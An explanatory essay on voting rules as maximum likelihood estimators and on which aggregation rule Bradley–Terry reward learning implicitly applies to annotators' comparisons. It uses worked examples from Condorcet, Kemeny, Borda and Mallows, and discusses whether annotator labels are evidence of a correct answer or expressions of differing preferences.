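# Voting rules as maximum likelihood estimators, and the rule inside Bradley–Terry reward learning

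## Votes, noise models and maximum likelihood

A voting rule takes a group's votes and returns a winner or a ranking of all the candidates. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, has mostly treated them as ways to settle matters between people who want different things. The Marquis de Condorcet published an older interpretation in 1785, in which there is a correct answer, voters disagree because they make mistakes, and a good rule recovers the answer from their votes. Young (1995), in *Optimal Voting Rules*, describes the goal as a rule that is most likely to find the best choice.

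If votes are fallible judgments about a correct answer, voting is a problem in statistics. Given a model of how voters make errors, one can calculate, for any set of votes, the answer under which those votes were most probable. This answer is the maximum likelihood estimate, and the calculation is itself a voting rule. In *Common Voting Rules as Maximum Likelihood Estimators*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2005) started from rules in common use and asked whether any model of voter error would make each one a maximum likelihood estimator. Part of their reason was practical, since someone who knows the error model behind a rule can judge whether that model is believable and change the rule if it isn't.

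The question now matters for language models because developers train them on comparisons of their outputs. The voter is an annotator, a person or AI system that ranks or compares outputs, and the candidate is a response, one output for a given prompt. Annotators often disagree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a developer who fits a single score to conflicting judgments is aggregating preferences, even if the developer thinks of it as estimation. The training therefore applies some voting rule, which is worth identifying.

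### Maximum likelihood with a coin

Two coins look alike, but one lands heads 70% of the time and the other 30%. Somebody picks one, tosses it five times and gets three heads and two tails in a particular order. Which coin was it?

The heads-heavy coin would produce that sequence with probability 0.7³ × 0.3² = 0.0309, and the tails-heavy coin would produce it with probability 0.3³ × 0.7² = 0.0132. The tosses are about 2.3 times as probable with the heads-heavy coin, so it is the maximum likelihood estimate, the hypothesis under which the observed data are most probable.

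The maximum likelihood hypothesis can differ from the most probable one. Suppose the coin came from a bag with nine tails-heavy coins for every heads-heavy one. Then the coin is still more likely to be tails-heavy, at odds of 27 to 7, because the five tosses are too little evidence to outweigh the nine-to-one ratio in the bag. Conitzer and Sandholm note that the two answers coincide when all the hypotheses start out equally probable.

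Suppose five annotators vote on which of two responses, X or Y, is better, and two pick X while three pick Y. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability 0.7, the arithmetic is the same as for the coins, and the estimate is Y. Any probability between one half and one gives the same winner, so for two responses the maximum likelihood estimate is the majority's choice.

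The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* calls the two assumptions here competence (each voter does better than chance, and equally well) and independence. The same votes can give a different estimate under different assumptions. If the annotators were right only 30% of the time, the estimate would flip to X, since the best guess would be whatever most of them rejected. The estimate would also be X if all five were better than chance but the two who picked X were right 90% of the time and the three who picked Y were right 60% of the time. The votes would then have probability 0.9² × 0.4³ = 0.0518 if X is better and 0.1² × 0.6³ = 0.0022 if Y is, so X, the minority's choice, would make the votes 24 times as probable as Y would.

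### Rankings, profiles and noise models

With more than two responses, a vote can carry more information. A ranking orders all the responses from best to worst, without ties. A profile is all the votes cast. A voting rule is a function from profiles to outcomes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that the rule is the function itself, whatever instructions are used to compute it. Two procedures that always return the same outcome from the same votes are therefore the same rule, even if one counts paper ballots and the other trains a neural network.

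A noise model gives the probability of each possible vote for each possible correct outcome. Three responses can be ranked in six ways, so if the correct outcome is a ranking, the noise model is a table with six rows (the true ranking) and six columns (the ranking an annotator reports). The probabilities in each row sum to one. If the correct outcome is only a best response, the table has three rows. Conitzer and Sandholm require votes to be independent given the correct outcome, and they require every annotator to share the same table. The second requirement excludes the case above with the 90% and 60% annotators.

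Under those restrictions, the probability of a whole profile is the product of the probabilities of its votes, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the outcome with the largest product. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum without changing which outcome comes first. Each vote then gives each possible outcome points equal to the logarithm of the vote's probability given that outcome, taken from the table, and the outcome with the most points wins, as in an election. The points are negative or zero, but this doesn't affect the order of the outcomes.

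### Reward models and the Bradley–Terry formula

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard way to train a language model on preferences. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and mark the one they prefer. Developers first use these marks to train a reward model, a function that gives each response a number, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers. The language model then produces responses, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, a small gap between two rewards can move a large share of the language model's output from one response to the other, so a seemingly minor error in the reward model can have a larger effect on the language model.

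To get from marks to numbers, the first stage needs a formula for how likely a preference is, given two rewards. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In terms of rewards r(a) and r(b) it reads:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

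Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training looks for the rewards that make the annotators' marks most probable. This is the same calculation as in the coin example, except that it estimates a number for every response instead of choosing between two coins, and it uses the Bradley–Terry formula as the noise model. Under certain conditions, the resulting reward model ranks responses in the same order as the Borda rule, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

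### Five annotators and four rules

Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give a small profile in which the choice of rule decides the winner. Their annotators rank three colours; with letters for the colours, two annotators rank X first, Z second and Y third, and three annotators rank Y first, X second and Z third. Each ranking contains three pairwise judgments, so the profile contains fifteen:

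| Comparison | Prefer the first | Prefer the second |
|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 2 | 3 |
| X against Z | 5 | 0 |
| Y against Z | 3 | 2 |

The plurality rule counts first places only. Y has three, X has two and Z has none, so Y wins.

The Copeland rule ranks responses by how many other responses they beat by majority. Y beats both X and Z, X beats only Z, and Z beats neither, so the ranking is Y, X, Z. Conitzer and Sandholm's version also subtracts the number of contests a response loses, which gives the same order whenever no contest is tied.

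With three responses, the Borda rule gives a response two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for a last place. With m responses, the points run from m − 1 down to 0. X gets 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7, Y gets 3 × 2 = 6, and Z gets 2. Each total is also the number of pairwise judgments that the response wins. For example, X wins two against Y and five against Z. Each response takes part in ten judgments, so the average probabilities of winning are 70% for X, 60% for Y and 20% for Z. The Borda ranking is therefore X, Y, Z.

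The Kemeny rule looks at whole rankings. For each of the six it counts how many of the fifteen judgments agree with it, and it returns the ranking with the most agreement:

| Ranking | Agreements out of 15 |
|---|---|
| Y, X, Z | 11 |
| X, Y, Z | 10 |
| X, Z, Y | 9 |
| Y, Z, X | 6 |
| Z, Y, X | 5 |
| Z, X, Y | 4 |

So Kemeny puts Y first, and the Borda ranking comes second by a single judgment.

There is a reasonable case for either winner. Three of the five annotators rank Y first, but the other two rank it last, while nobody places X below second. Borda and Condorcet disagreed over this question in the eighteenth century, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* it remains open. Mathias Risse and Steven Brams are among those who favour the response that wins its majority contests, and Donald Saari and Michael Dummett are among those who favour Borda's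 winner. Such conflicts may not be very common. The same entry reports that Michael Regenwetter and his colleagues examined data from a variety of elections and found that the usual rules agreed perfectly in many of them. Whether the rules agree as often on comparisons of language-model responses is a separate empirical question.

### The axioms

Social choice theorists usually compare rules by general properties, which they call axioms. Seven of them matter for reward learning:

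- A rule is Pareto optimal if it never puts a response ahead of one that every annotator ranks higher.
- A rule is monotone if moving a response up in some annotators' rankings, with all else unchanged, never harms that response.
- A rule satisfies the majority axiom if a response that more than half of the annotators rank first always wins.
- A rule is Condorcet consistent if it elects the Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other by majority, whenever there is one.
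- A rule satisfies reinforcement if two groups of annotators that yield the same outcome separately also yield it together.
- A rule satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives if its order of two responses depends only on how each annotator orders those two.
- A rule is independent of clones if adding or removing near-copies of a response, which every annotator ranks next to one another with nothing in between, changes neither whether one of the copies wins nor whether any given other response does.

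Maura-Rivero and colleagues define the majority axiom with "at least half", but if four annotators split two and two, that version requires two winners at once, so the stricter "more than half" is safer. Some authors call reinforcement "consistency", but statisticians use that word to mean that an estimate approaches the truth as data accumulate.

Work on AI alignment has also adapted the axioms to systems that return rewards or probabilities instead of a winner. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) defines Pareto optimality for rewards as the requirement that if all annotators prefer one response to another, it must get the higher reward. It adds pairwise majority consistency, a stronger relative of Condorcet consistency, which requires the rewards to reproduce the majority's whole ranking if the majority verdicts form one. In the five-annotator profile, they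 form the ranking Y, X, Z. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) treats rules that assign each response a probability, where monotonicity means that a response that moves up cannot lose probability. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) takes the clone axiom from Tideman's 1987 work. The axiom is especially relevant to language models because they can easily produce twenty paraphrases of one answer.

No rule satisfies every property on the list. Among rules that return winners, every Condorcet-consistent rule violates reinforcement, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on voting methods shows with a profile of nine voters. Copeland is therefore Condorcet-consistent but violates reinforcement, while Borda does the reverse. Someone who finds both properties attractive can't choose between the two rules on the basis of the axioms alone.

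The statistical reading gives a different basis for choosing between X and Y. If there is a correct answer behind the five rankings, X and Y are rival estimates of it, and each is the better estimate under some assumption about how annotators err. To choose between them, we need to know which kinds of mistakes favor each one.

This suggests an order of work for someone with a preference-learning objective. The first step is to decide what the labels mean, because annotators who want different things are not making errors, and a noise model would have no errors to describe. The second is to derive the rule that the objective implements and check which axioms it satisfies, since these predict how the learned rewards will behave when annotators disagree or when the data contain many near-copies. The third is to test the noise model against the comparisons. If it fails, the next step is to replace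 it and derive the rule again, because a new noise model will often lead to a different rule.

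## Deciding whether annotators' labels are evidence or preferences

The coin in the last section favoured either heads or tails, so the estimate could be right or wrong. There may be no fact about which of two responses to a prompt is better.

Conitzer and Sandholm contrast the two views of voting from the last section. In the preference-aggregation view, voters want different things, and the goal is a compromise that leaves the group as well off as possible. In the truth-tracking view, votes are noisy reports of a correct answer. Conitzer and Sandholm call this second view especially sensible for tasks such as selecting documents.

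Work on reward learning usually assumes, without argument, that labels are evidence of a shared truth. According to Halpern and colleagues, the standard methods treat annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around that truth. This approach has worked well on tasks where annotators mostly agree, but it is harder to defend where ideas of good behaviour differ between cultures and backgrounds.

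### The truth-tracking reading in political philosophy

Political philosophers have long argued about the same choice. Rousseau wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that citizens voting on a law are judging whether it fits the general will (roughly, the common interest), and that a citizen who loses the vote was mistaken. *Rousseau's General Will* (1988), by Bernard Grofman and Scott Feld, connected this view with Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority of independent, better-than-chance voters becomes more likely to be right as the group grows.

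Joshua Cohen's *An Epistemic Conception of Democracy* (1986) gives three requirements for treating votes as evidence about a correct answer. The standard of correctness must be independent of the vote, votes must express beliefs about what meets that standard, and voters must be willing to revise their beliefs in light of other people's. The first two requirements also apply to annotators. The third fits badly with a statistical model that assumes independent labels, because people who revise their beliefs after hearing each other no longer give independent reports.

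Christian List and Robert Goodin extended the jury theorem to more than two options in *Epistemic Democracy* (2001). They showed that each voter only needs to be more likely to pick the correct option than any one wrong option. With three responses, voters who are right 40% of the time and pick each wrong response 30% of the time would meet this condition. *Voting rules as statistical estimators* (Pivato, 2011) derives the plurality rule as the maximum likelihood estimator in a similar setting, where voters are equally competent and all wrong answers are equally likely.

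William Riker, in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), objected that reasonable voting rules can produce different winners from the same votes, so there is no popular will for them to reveal. I think this damages the truth-tracking reading less than it seems to, because two statistical methods can also give different estimates of something real.

David Estlund raised a different problem in *Democratic Authority* (2008). If the majority is very likely to be right, outvoted people are supposed to conclude that they were wrong, even when they have good reasons for their view. An annotator with rare expertise is in the same position. The assumption that voters judge independently is also doubtful. Pivato calls it highly unrealistic, because voters draw on common sources of information and discuss the question with one another. For some questions there may be no independent standard of correctness,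 in which case the voters' competence is irrelevant.

### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, divides the work of annotators more finely. In the extension role, annotators stand in for the system's designers and try to answer as the designers would. In the evidence role, they provide independent evidence, either about a fact or about what a community believes or prefers. In the authority role, their judgments count because of who they are, as a small legislature's would, and they can settle a question without claiming to have found the correct answer. Coyne derives different designs from these roles:

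| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to validate | How to aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the designers would | Which response best fits company policy | Agreement with the designers' own labels, or between annotators | Usually one verdict per comparison |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Whether the response is true, given what they know | Agreement between annotators | Usually one verdict per comparison |
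| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Whether most people would find the response offensive | Neither kind of agreement | The percentage on each side |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Whether the system should be able to produce the response | Neither kind of agreement | A matter of fairness, with majority rule as one starting point |

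The first two rows fit the truth-tracking reading, although the truth in the first row is only what the designers think. Authority fits the preference-aggregation reading. The third row falls between the two readings because the fact to be estimated is itself a distribution of opinion, so a developer who removes dissenting annotators can no longer measure it.

Projects differ in which role they assume for annotators' labels. Coyne classes InstructGPT, an early OpenAI language model trained on human feedback, as extension. Its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject prospective annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne reads Anthropic's work from the same year, 2022, as treating labels as evidence. Anthropic's researchers mostly let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and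 didn't filter them by agreement.

### Two meanings of a 60–40 split

Suppose 100 annotators compare X with Y, and 60 choose X. On the truth-tracking reading, if annotators do better than chance, X is probably the better response and the other 40 made a mistake. If each annotator is right 60% of the time, these labels are 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300, times as likely when X is better as when Y is. A 6–4 split among ten annotators gives a ratio of only 2.25, so collecting more labels can show which response is better even though each label is weak evidence.

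On the preference-aggregation reading, the 60% is an estimate of the share of the population that prefers X. The margin of error is about ten percentage points with 100 randomly chosen annotators and about one point with 10,000. More labels tell the developer the minority's size more precisely but don't shrink it, so the developer still has to decide what to do about the minority.

We can't tell the two cases apart from the labels, because each new annotator has a 60% chance of choosing X in both. Bradley–Terry training on this pair alone would also give the same reward gap in both, ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. If one response is better, that gap measures how easily annotators can recognise it; otherwise it measures how unevenly opinion is split.

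Whether labels are evidence or preferences already matters when developers prepare the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent projects replace conflicting labels with the majority's label before training, so a 60–40 split becomes 100–0. This makes sense if the 40% were mistakes, but if they were preferences, it erases the views of a large minority.

### Comparing annotators with themselves

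The developer can give the same annotators the same comparison again. If every annotator has a 60% chance of choosing X each time, an annotator gives the same answer twice with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, and two different annotators agree equally often. If instead 60 annotators always prefer X and 40 always prefer Y, two annotators chosen at random still agree about 52% of the time, but each annotator gives the same answer every time.

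Let W be the rate at which annotators agree with themselves, and B the rate at which they agree with each other, on the same comparisons. Then

(W − B) / (1 − B)

is the share of the variation in labels that comes from stable differences between annotators. It is zero in the first case and one in the second. If W were 76% and B were 52%, it would be one half. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer, so the repeats should come after a delay.

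The published figures for W and B mostly come from different datasets. In a test of self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared responses to their own ChatGPT queries and repeated the task three days later. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% when the first preference was strong and 59% when it was slight. The sample is small, so the margin of error is at least ten points. These people were judging which answer they themselves would rather receive, which is a clear case of preference. They still often failed to repeat their choice, so inconsistency alone is not evidence that a correct answer exists.

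Figures for agreement between annotators are more common:

- *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) had three experts label each of 5,651 comparisons. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time.
- *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) compared specially trained annotators with an external group on 209 items and found 70% agreement. The groups chose opposite responses in only 4.5% of cases, so most of the disagreement was about whether the two responses were equally good.
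- *Diverging Preferences* (2024) found diverging preferences in about 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 comparisons. Its weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals one when agreement is perfect, was 0.27 there and 0.39 in another dataset, HelpSteer2.

The 68% and the 71.4% come from different people, tasks and answer scales, so they can't be combined in the formula or used to show that people contradict themselves about as often as they contradict each other. A model's accuracy can also exceed the rate at which annotators agree, although *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* treats the 71.4% as a practical ceiling. In the 60–40 example, annotators agree with each other 52% of the time, but a model that always picks X matches 60% of the labels.

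*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) measures how well annotators agree with themselves and with each other, but for ratings of how similar two responses are. It reports that annotators' ratings were highly stable when they saw the same pair again after a substantial delay and in reversed order. Between annotators, the rank correlation was 0.69 for similarity of form and only 0.45 for similarity of meaning. The annotators seem to have had stable but different ideas of what counts as the same meaning, even though nobody had asked for their preferences.

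Annotators can be perfectly consistent while answering different questions, which seriously complicates the test. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. People also often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Repeating items can reveal these answers, but these answers look much like random error about a real fact.

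Self-agreement therefore has to be read together with a prior judgment about whether a correct answer exists:

| | Annotators contradict themselves about as often as each other | Annotators are steady but contradict each other |
|---|---|---|
| There is a correct answer | Random error: collect more labels | Different skills, beliefs or readings of the question: choose better annotators or clarify the question |
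| There is no correct answer | Weak or missing preferences: treat the responses as nearly tied | Different wants or readings: clarify the question, then choose a rule to settle what remains |

### A fact, a harm and a tone

If a response recommends a dose of medication, the dose is right or wrong whatever anyone thinks, so Coyne treats the labels as evidence about facts. The developer should look for annotators with medical knowledge and ask them whether the dose is correct. If the labels split 60–40 and individual annotators change their answers when asked again, more labels will help. If the minority consistently rejects the dose, the developer should find out why before collecting more. They may be pharmacists who noticed a drug interaction, or people who all read the same outdated leaflet. In either case, the assumption of independent, equally competent annotators fails, but the question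 still has a correct answer.

Annotators tend to agree more where answers are easier to check. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics*, kappa was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, against 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. The gap is smaller than one might expect, and experts evidently disagree a lot about verifiable subjects too.

Harmfulness is harder because the word covers several questions. For a response about mixing cleaning products, a chemist can determine whether the mixture gives off a toxic gas. Whether the response would offend people depends on a community's standards. There may be no independent answer to whether an assistant should refuse, in which case either the designers or a representative group could decide. If a developer asks only "Is this harmful?", a 60–40 split may combine disagreements over all three questions, and no single noise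 model describes it. Coyne recommends splitting such a task into its parts and designing the annotation for each part separately. The parts must then be weighed against each other, as Coyne acknowledges, but annotators also do this implicitly when they give a single overall label.

The choice of annotators can have a large effect on the aggregated labels. In two datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic and leaned in particular directions. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's harm classification flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This is a good reason to measure consistency before aggregating, but it doesn't show that the filtered labels are more correct. If the question is what the public will accept, removing annotators also changes which part of the public the labels represent.

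Suppose two replies differ in tone, one excited and one neutral. Coyne thinks neither tone is objectively right and the designers are entitled to choose, since the product is theirs. The annotators' job is then extension, and the 40 who prefer the other tone have misjudged what the designers want. Better instructions should reduce their number. A developer who wants to please users would instead treat the same labels as preferences. If annotators agreed with themselves 95% of the time and with each other 52% of the time, about 90% of the variation would come from stable differences between annotators. It might then be better to offer both tones than to search for the right one.

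### Mixed roles

Some combinations of roles make sense. If designers want annotators to track an objective standard of harm, annotators act as an extension of the designers by providing evidence about that standard. Evidence and authority can also go together. Coyne borrows Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because jurors are chosen at random.

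A developer that treats annotators as an extension of the company, selecting them for agreement with it and overruling them when they disagree, can't also claim that they have authority as representatives of the public. Coyne warns that combining the two could make the annotators appear responsible for a system's harms even though the company kept control.

The existence of a correct answer also doesn't always settle which role is appropriate. Coyne's example is whether a language model should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. There is a fact about who won, but Coyne assigns the task to the authority role because refusing raises questions of democratic legitimacy. Annotators are judging what the system should do, and the fact about who won doesn't fully answer that.

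### Average utility as the thing to estimate

In a position between the two readings, annotators may want different things and also make mistakes about what they want, while the developer tries to estimate how well each response serves them on average. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, analyzes this case for large populations. Voter i gets utility uᵢ(a) from option a but reports vᵢ(a) = uᵢ(a) + εᵢ(a), where the errors average zero and are independent across voters. People's utility scales may also differ, so each voter has an unknown scale factor cᵢ, which averages one. The target is the average of cᵢuᵢ(a) over all voters, and the planner picks the option with the highest average report.

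Pivato proves that, with probability at least 1 − p, this option comes within δ of the best possible average utility whenever the number of voters is at least

8(M²σ_c² + σ_ε²) / (pδ²)

Here M bounds the typical size of the utilities, and σ_c² and σ_ε² bound the variances of the scale factors and the errors. In Pivato's example, with M = 5, σ_c² = 1 and σ_ε² = 5, 600,000 voters guarantee at least a 99% chance of coming within 0.2, though fewer may be enough in practice. The errors cancel out as the population grows, but the differences between people remain in the average, which should include them.

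Averaging also works under the truth-tracking reading. In *Voting rules as statistical estimators*, Pivato assumes that each option has one true utility for everyone, which voters report with noise. Choosing the option with the highest average report then maximises expected utility, if a higher total of reports means a higher expected true utility. A developer who averages numerical ratings could therefore pick the same response on either reading, and would need to choose between the readings only to interpret the remaining disagreement.

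Annotators usually give comparisons instead of utilities, but Pivato shows that the Borda rule still comes close to maximising average utility in a large population if a plausible random process links people's utilities to their rankings. *Condorcet meets Bentham* (Pivato 2015) gives conditions under which a Condorcet winner exists and also maximises average utility. Under such conditions, the conflict between Borda and Condorcet matters much less than it did for the five annotators.

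These conditions can fail even with two responses. If the 40 annotators who prefer Y care three times as much as the 60 who prefer X, Y produces more total utility, by 120 to 60. Borda and Condorcet both still choose X, because a comparison records which response someone prefers but not how much they care.

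## Deriving a voting rule from a noise model: from Condorcet to Kemeny

A developer who treats labels as evidence about a correct answer must also specify how annotators err, and the voting rule follows from that. Condorcet first derived a voting rule this way in 1785, and the derivation takes a few lines of algebra.

### Two options and the jury theorem

In Condorcet's jury theorem, each voter independently picks the better of two options with the same probability p, above one half. The majority's chance of being right then approaches one as the group grows. If p is 0.6, a majority of five voters is right 68% of the time, a majority of eleven 75% and a majority of 101 about 98%. In a large group the share of correct votes is almost always close to 60%, so it rarely falls below half.

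The theorem concerns votes that have not yet been cast. Once the votes are in, if all voters are equally accurate, the strength of the evidence depends only on the margin, so a 55–45 split is as strong evidence as a 10–0 vote.

### Condorcet's model for three or more options

*Optimal Group Decisions* (Young, 1994) illustrates the three-option case with a choice between crime policies: hiring more police (A), longer prison sentences (B), and training programmes for ex-convicts (C). The voters all want the policy that reduces crime most per dollar, so there is a true ranking, but they disagree about what it is. In Condorcet's model, each voter orders each pair of options correctly with the same probability p > 1/2. Each judgment is independent of the voter's other judgments and of everyone else's.

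Take any possible ranking R. Let M be the number of pairwise judgments in the profile and s(R) the number that agree with R. If R is the true ranking, the agreeing judgments are correct and the rest are mistakes, so the probability of the profile is proportional to

p^s(R) × (1 − p)^(M − s(R))

The logarithm of this is

M ln(1 − p) + s(R) ln(p / (1 − p))

The first term is the same for every ranking. In the second, ln(p / (1 − p)) is positive because p is above one half. The votes are therefore most probable under the ranking with the largest s(R). The Kemeny rule selects this ranking, the one that agrees with the most pairwise judgments.

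The maximum likelihood ranking doesn't depend on the exact value of p, so a developer who accepts the model needn't know how accurate the annotators are, only that they share one accuracy and that it is better than chance. The annotators also don't all have to compare every pair, because s(R) and M are computed from whatever judgments there are.

### Sixty voters and a cycle

Condorcet's own example has sixty voters: 23 rank the options ABC, 17 BCA, 2 BAC, 10 CAB and 8 CBA. Majorities prefer A to B (33–27) and B to C (42–18), but also C to A (35–25). These majorities form a cycle, so no ranking can respect all three of them, and there is no Condorcet winner. The Kemeny rule still gives an answer:

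| Ranking | Agreements out of 180 |
|---|---|
| BCA | 42 + 35 + 27 = 104 |
| ABC | 33 + 42 + 25 = 100 |
| BAC | 27 + 25 + 42 = 94 |
| CAB | 35 + 33 + 18 = 86 |
| CBA | 18 + 27 + 35 = 80 |
| ACB | 25 + 18 + 33 = 76 |

With three options there is a shortcut, which Young calls Condorcet's rule of three. Every ranking contradicts at least one majority in the cycle, so the ranking with the most agreements contradicts only the narrowest. Here that is A's 33–27 win over B. Dropping it leaves B's win over C and C's win over A, which give the ranking BCA.

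The Borda scores are 69 for B, 58 for A and 53 for C, so the Borda ranking is BAC. Plurality gives ABC, with 23, 19 and 18 first-place votes. A therefore comes first, second or last depending on the rule.

The value of p doesn't affect which ranking comes first, but it does affect how much we should trust the result. BCA leads ABC by four agreements, so the votes are (p / (1 − p))⁴ times as probable under BCA as under ABC. If all six rankings were equally likely beforehand and p is 0.6, the probability that BCA is the true ranking is 82%. If p is 0.51, it falls to 27%.

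### Condorcet's text and Young's reconstruction

For more than three options, Condorcet said to delete the smallest majorities in turn until the rest no longer conflicted. This fails when a small majority lies outside the cycle. Suppose a fourth option, D, loses to each of A, B and C by 31 to 29. Those three majorities are the smallest, so his method deletes them first. It then deletes the 33–27 majority, which leaves B above C above A but gives D no place, even though a majority put D below each of the others. The Kemeny rule gives the ranking BCAD.

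Scholars puzzled over the passage for two centuries. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, worked from the probability model instead of the recipe and credited Condorcet with a statistically correct rule for finding the most likely ranking. *Optimal Group Decisions* concludes that Condorcet became confused when there were more than three options. Either way, the calculation above solves the problem for any number of options. It estimates the whole ranking, and the top option in that ranking is not always the one most likely to be best.

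The rule is named after John Kemeny, who derived it in 1959 by treating rankings as data and looking for their average. He measured the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. The median ranking is the one with the smallest total distance from the votes. Since every pairwise judgment either agrees or disagrees with a ranking, the median ranking also has the most agreements, which makes it the maximum likelihood ranking.

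Kemeny left open whether to use the median or the mean, which minimises the sum of squared distances. Young argues for the median with a profile of 41 voters, in which 21 report ABC, 5 BCA, 4 CAB and 11 CBA. The median is ABC. The mean is BAC, even though more than half of the voters put A first. Squaring gives extra weight to the 11 CBA voters, who are furthest from the majority, and they move B above A mainly because they like C.

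The Kemeny rule can therefore also be justified under the preference-aggregation reading, as a compromise between voters when there is no true ranking. Young gives an axiomatic justification: it is the only ranking rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike, is Pareto optimal, and satisfies both reinforcement and a weakened form of independence of irrelevant alternatives. The weakened form requires only that options next to one another in the final ranking keep their order if the options above and below them are removed.

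Kemeny is also Condorcet consistent. If a Condorcet winner weren't ranked first, swapping it with the option just above it would increase the ranking's pairwise agreements with voters. Condorcet consistency conflicts with reinforcement for rules that return winners, but Kemeny can satisfy both because it returns rankings, and reinforcement for rankings applies only when two groups agree on the entire order.

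Young shows the practical value of the weakened axiom with an example of 100 voters and six options, three of which are red herrings. The Borda rule ranks the three serious options BAC on their own and CAB when the red herrings are included. The Kemeny rule ranks them ABC in both cases.

### The Mallows model

In Condorcet's model, a voter judges each pair independently, so the voter can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. With three options, such a cycle occurs with probability p(1 − p), which is 24% when p is 0.6. An annotator who submits a ranking can't submit a cycle, so the model gives probability to votes that never occur.

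Colin Mallows introduced a model in 1957 that allows only rankings. As Liu and Moitra (2021), in *Robust Voting Rules from Algorithmic Robust Statistics*, define it, the probability of a vote is

φ^d / Z

where d is the number of pairs that the vote orders differently from the true ranking, φ lies between 0 and 1, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. At φ = 0 every voter reports the truth, and at φ = 1 every ranking is equally likely.

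Discarding the cyclic votes from Condorcet's model and rescaling the rest gives exactly this model, with φ = (1 − p)/p. For p = 0.6, φ is 2/3. If the true ranking is ABC, the probabilities are:

| Reported ranking | Pairs reversed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| ABC | 0 | 28.4% |
| ACB or BAC | 1 | 18.9% each |
| BCA or CAB | 2 | 12.6% each |
| CBA | 3 | 8.4% |

Z is the same whichever ranking is true, so it cancels when we compare rankings, and the maximum likelihood estimate is again the Kemeny ranking. The impossible cyclic votes therefore do not invalidate Condorcet's derivation.

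The accuracies do change, though. Adding up the rows shows that a voter orders A and B correctly 60% of the time, B and C also 60%, and A and C 66%. Anyone who has to report a consistent ranking will do better on distant pairs, so finding that annotators are more accurate on distant pairs is not by itself evidence against the Mallows model.

### Distant pairs that are easier to judge

Separately collected pair labels have no such built-in effect, and for them Condorcet's assumption of equal accuracy is hard to believe, because telling an excellent response from a terrible one should be easier than choosing between two good ones. Drissi-Bakhkhat and Truchon (2004), in *Maximum likelihood approach to vote aggregation with variable probabilities*, kept the rest of Condorcet's model but let accuracy rise with the distance between two options in the true ranking.

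A judgment that agrees with a ranking then earns it ln(p / (1 − p)) points, with the p for that distance. Let neighbours be worth α points and the top and bottom of three options α + β. The score of a ranking is

α × (all agreements) + β × (votes for its top option over its bottom option)

For Condorcet's sixty voters, BCA scores 104α + 27β, since 27 voters prefer B to A. BAC scores 94α + 42β, since 42 prefer B to C. BAC scores higher than BCA when β is more than two thirds of α. If voters order neighbours correctly 60% of the time, BAC has the higher score when they order the top and bottom correctly more than about 66.3% of the time. If that second figure is 70%, the votes are 13 times as probable under BAC as under BCA.

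BAC is also the Borda ranking. Truchon (2006), in *Borda and the Maximum Likelihood Approach to Vote Aggregation*, proved that the most probable ranking is the Borda ranking for every profile and any number of options if α = β, so that the log-odds of a correct judgment are proportional to distance. For example, if accuracy is 60% for neighbours, it is about 69% for options two places apart and 77% for options three places apart.

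The proof swaps two neighbours in a ranking, say s directly above t. Every vote for s over a third option then counts for one step less, and every vote for t over that option counts for one step more. When the votes between s and t are included, the swap lowers the score by exactly the Borda score of s minus that of t. The best ranking must therefore list the options in order of their Borda scores. In the sixty-voter profile with α = β = 1, BAC scores 136 and ABC scores 125, and the difference of 11 equals B's Borda score minus A's.

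So the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet depends partly on how much easier distant pairs are to judge than neighbouring ones, which can be measured. It also depends on how the labels were collected. When the labels come from whole rankings under the Mallows model, with accuracies of 60% for neighbours and 66.3% for the distant pair, BCA is the clear estimate. If the labels were independent for each pair, the same accuracies would leave BCA and BAC almost level.

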